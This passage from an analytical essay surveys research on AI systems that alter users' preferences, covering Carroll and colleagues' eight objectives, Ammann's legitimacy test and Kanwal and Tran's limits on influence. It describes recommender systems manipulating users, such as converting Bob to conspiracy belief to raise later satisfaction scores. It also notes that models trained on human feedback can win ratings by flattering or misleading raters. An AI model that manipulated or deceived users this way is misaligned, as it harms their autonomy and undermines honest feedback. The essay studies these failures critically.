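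Their main example is Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob starts out disliking them. He scores each step at −100 if the system shows him one and 10 if it doesn't. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores another at +100 and going without at −100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. These are the running totals when each step counts according to how Bob feels at that step:

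| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system never shows conspiracies | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| It always shows them | −100 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 800 |
| It always shows them, as the original Bob would score it | −100 | −200 | −300 | −400 | −1,000 |

Changing Bob lowers his satisfaction at the first step but raises it at every later one, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. The aim of keeping him as satisfied as possible at each moment is enough to produce this plan, without any dislike of Bob or special interest in conspiracies.

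Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two states of the person and a change that can't be undone. Suppose the average satisfaction per step available after the change is higher than the best average available without it. Then, if the machine plans far enough ahead, every plan that maximises satisfaction as felt at each moment will change the person, because enough later steps will make up for any initial loss of satisfaction.

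Planning only a short way ahead doesn't solve the problem. A system that plans one step ahead will serve clickbait because people click on it now, even though it makes them trust the system less later. A system with a longer horizon would account for that loss of trust, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But planning further ahead also creates other incentives to influence people, even as it removes some.

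A defender of the rule could say that Bob does gain if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the two Bobs use the same scale and that their scores can be added. If the original Bob knew how the system worked, he could protect himself by scoring the first conspiracy at −10,000. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. The definition of considered values gives a more direct answer, since the converted Bob's preferences presumably depend on false beliefs, so he wouldn't hold them with good information. This answer doesn't apply to Mara, who is well informed at both ages.

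### Eight rules for choosing among a person's values

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a machine could follow. The names in this table are simplified in places:

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the machine does with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Converts him |
| Final | The person's at the end | Converts him |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer if he began as one |
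| Short-sighted | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer if he is one |
| Natural change | Those the person would have had at each moment without the machine | Leaves him alone |
| Real-time with no influence | The person's at each moment, provided the machine doesn't alter how they develop | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged | Those of one state chosen as correct | Depends on the choice |
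| Unanimous improvement | Those of every state the person could be in | Leaves him alone |

The first four trust the person as she is at a particular time. Using final scores is even riskier than using real-time ones, because the machine can ignore every objection she makes along the way. Initial scores protect Bob, but they would also hold people to whatever they wanted when the machine first learned about them. If someone began with unhealthy habits of thought, a therapy chatbot might encourage those habits permanently.

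Using a person's initial scores doesn't guarantee that the machine will leave their values alone. In a variation on Parfit's poet, Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet even if it won't make him happy, but does nothing about it. A machine could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it and score every further step at −10. A machine that follows his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he is miserable. A machine that adds up his satisfaction at each moment leaves him alone, but the same rule converts Bob, whom the initial-scores rule protects.

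The next two objectives are meant to remove the machine's influence. The first scores events by the values a person would have had without the machine. This allows for natural growth, but Derek would have gone on longing to be a poet, so the machine still pushes him to become one. The second forbids all influence, which prevents this but often leaves the machine with nothing it may do. Neither objective rewards the machine for helping people develop beyond what they would have managed alone, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

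A designer can instead pick one set of values as the correct one. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition does this, as do attempts to correct people's choices for known biases. This works if the designer picks well, but it requires a normative assumption of the kind the other rules were meant to avoid.

Carroll and colleagues devised the last objective themselves. The machine may act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as inaction. Among the plans that meet this condition, it picks one for which no alternative is better for some versions without being worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but every version agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the machine may encourage either career. Such agreement is rare, however.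 In Bob's case, only inaction meets the condition. The rule also doesn't settle whether Mara should accept the partnership, because declining is worse for her at 35 and accepting is worse for her at 50.

No formula based only on the scores could get every case right. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is on the sofa scrolling through bad news and doesn't want her digital trainer to bother her. A nudge would get her exercising, and she would then want more nudges. Her scores are identical to Bob's, and the machine can change them in the same ways. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana, and I can't imagine defending anyone who would convert Bob.

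 The difference lies in what is happening to them, which the numbers leave out.

Existing systems follow some of these rules, though no one chose them. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks over time roughly follow the real-time rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to the final one, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get good ratings by flattering or misleading them.

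Pettigrew's weighted sum is not among the eight. Carroll and colleagues consider it a significant advance, but they point out that a person who sets new weights at every decision may keep abandoning her own plans. They also suspect that the sum counts some things twice. For example, Bob's dislike of conspiracies may already include his view of how much a happy conspiracy theorist's opinion should matter.

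### Judging how the change came about

Since the scores don't capture the difference between Diana and Bob, some researchers look at the process that changed them. Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, makes the same argument. In both works, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it happens, not on what the person ends up valuing.

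Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and keeps going to concerts until he hears it. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. A third watches whatever a recommendation system offers and becomes obsessed with jazz. Ammann's provisional test is how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. The first change passes the test, the second fails, and the third is in between.

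The test also counts against a machine that keeps people as they are. An assistant that chose all of Mara's activities to suit her tastes at 35 might never coerce her, but it would give her fewer chances to discover other things she might like.

However, being able to stop can't be the whole test. Nobody can undo becoming a parent, and a depressed patient may be glad of a treatment that changed what she wanted in ways she couldn't control. Even when the test disqualifies some of a person's values, it doesn't rank the rest. If Mara's ambition at 35 and her devotion at 50 both developed legitimately, the test gives no reason to favor either one.

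A related debate is about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. As Carroll and colleagues report, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by her own judgement afterwards. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could produce that judgement, and suggested that she should approve of the nudge both before and after. This stricter test rules out converting Bob and also nudging Diana, who doesn't want the nudge beforehand.

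### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should govern how preferences develop. Under their proposal, Constructive Alignment, a machine tries to improve a person's life within five limits:

- It should not increase conflict between her momentary wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her deeper values.
- She should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
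- It should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

One limit can rule out a change that another would allow. The second limit alone would allow Bob's conversion, because he would endorse it afterward, but the third forbids changing him so quickly and the fourth forbids giving him false beliefs.

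The third limit is hard to set. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between a person's preferences and the baseline at every step and add up the gaps. Suppose an assistant once persuaded Mara to value her family 5 points more on a 100-point scale, and the change lasted. With monthly steps, this one change would use 60 points of the assistant's allowance in a year and 300 in five years. A lasting beneficial change could therefore exceed the limit when a harmful one that soon wore off would not.

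The baseline matters too. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education it might be what a human tutor would have achieved. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose preferences are already developing under addiction or discrimination. This is close to Elster's worry about people who have adapted to poor options. They present the five limits as one possible set, and leave the baseline, the measures and the size of each limit for later work. They also argue that systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements, ranging from none for a calculator to extensive ones for a daily companion.

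### Managing without a theory

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single rule is best, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. A sensible friend might remind her of her earlier request, ask whether it still stands, and then let her order. Similarly, societies hold elections even though no voting rule meets every reasonable condition.

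This seems right for many everyday conflicts. Mara could ask the firm for a partnership with a review after five years, or for two free weekends a month. Either arrangement would give her less than she wants at 35 and less than she will want at 50, but she could probably accept it at both ages. Her assistant could suggest either one without deciding whether her earlier or later values have authority.

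Friends have some advantages over machines here. They usually have limited influence, they see how things turn out, and different friends make different mistakes. If a company built one compromise into an assistant used by millions of people, any mistake in it would be repeated across all their lives. Some decisions also leave no room for compromise. Doctors either treat Margo's pneumonia or let her die of it, and either choice puts one set of her values above the other.
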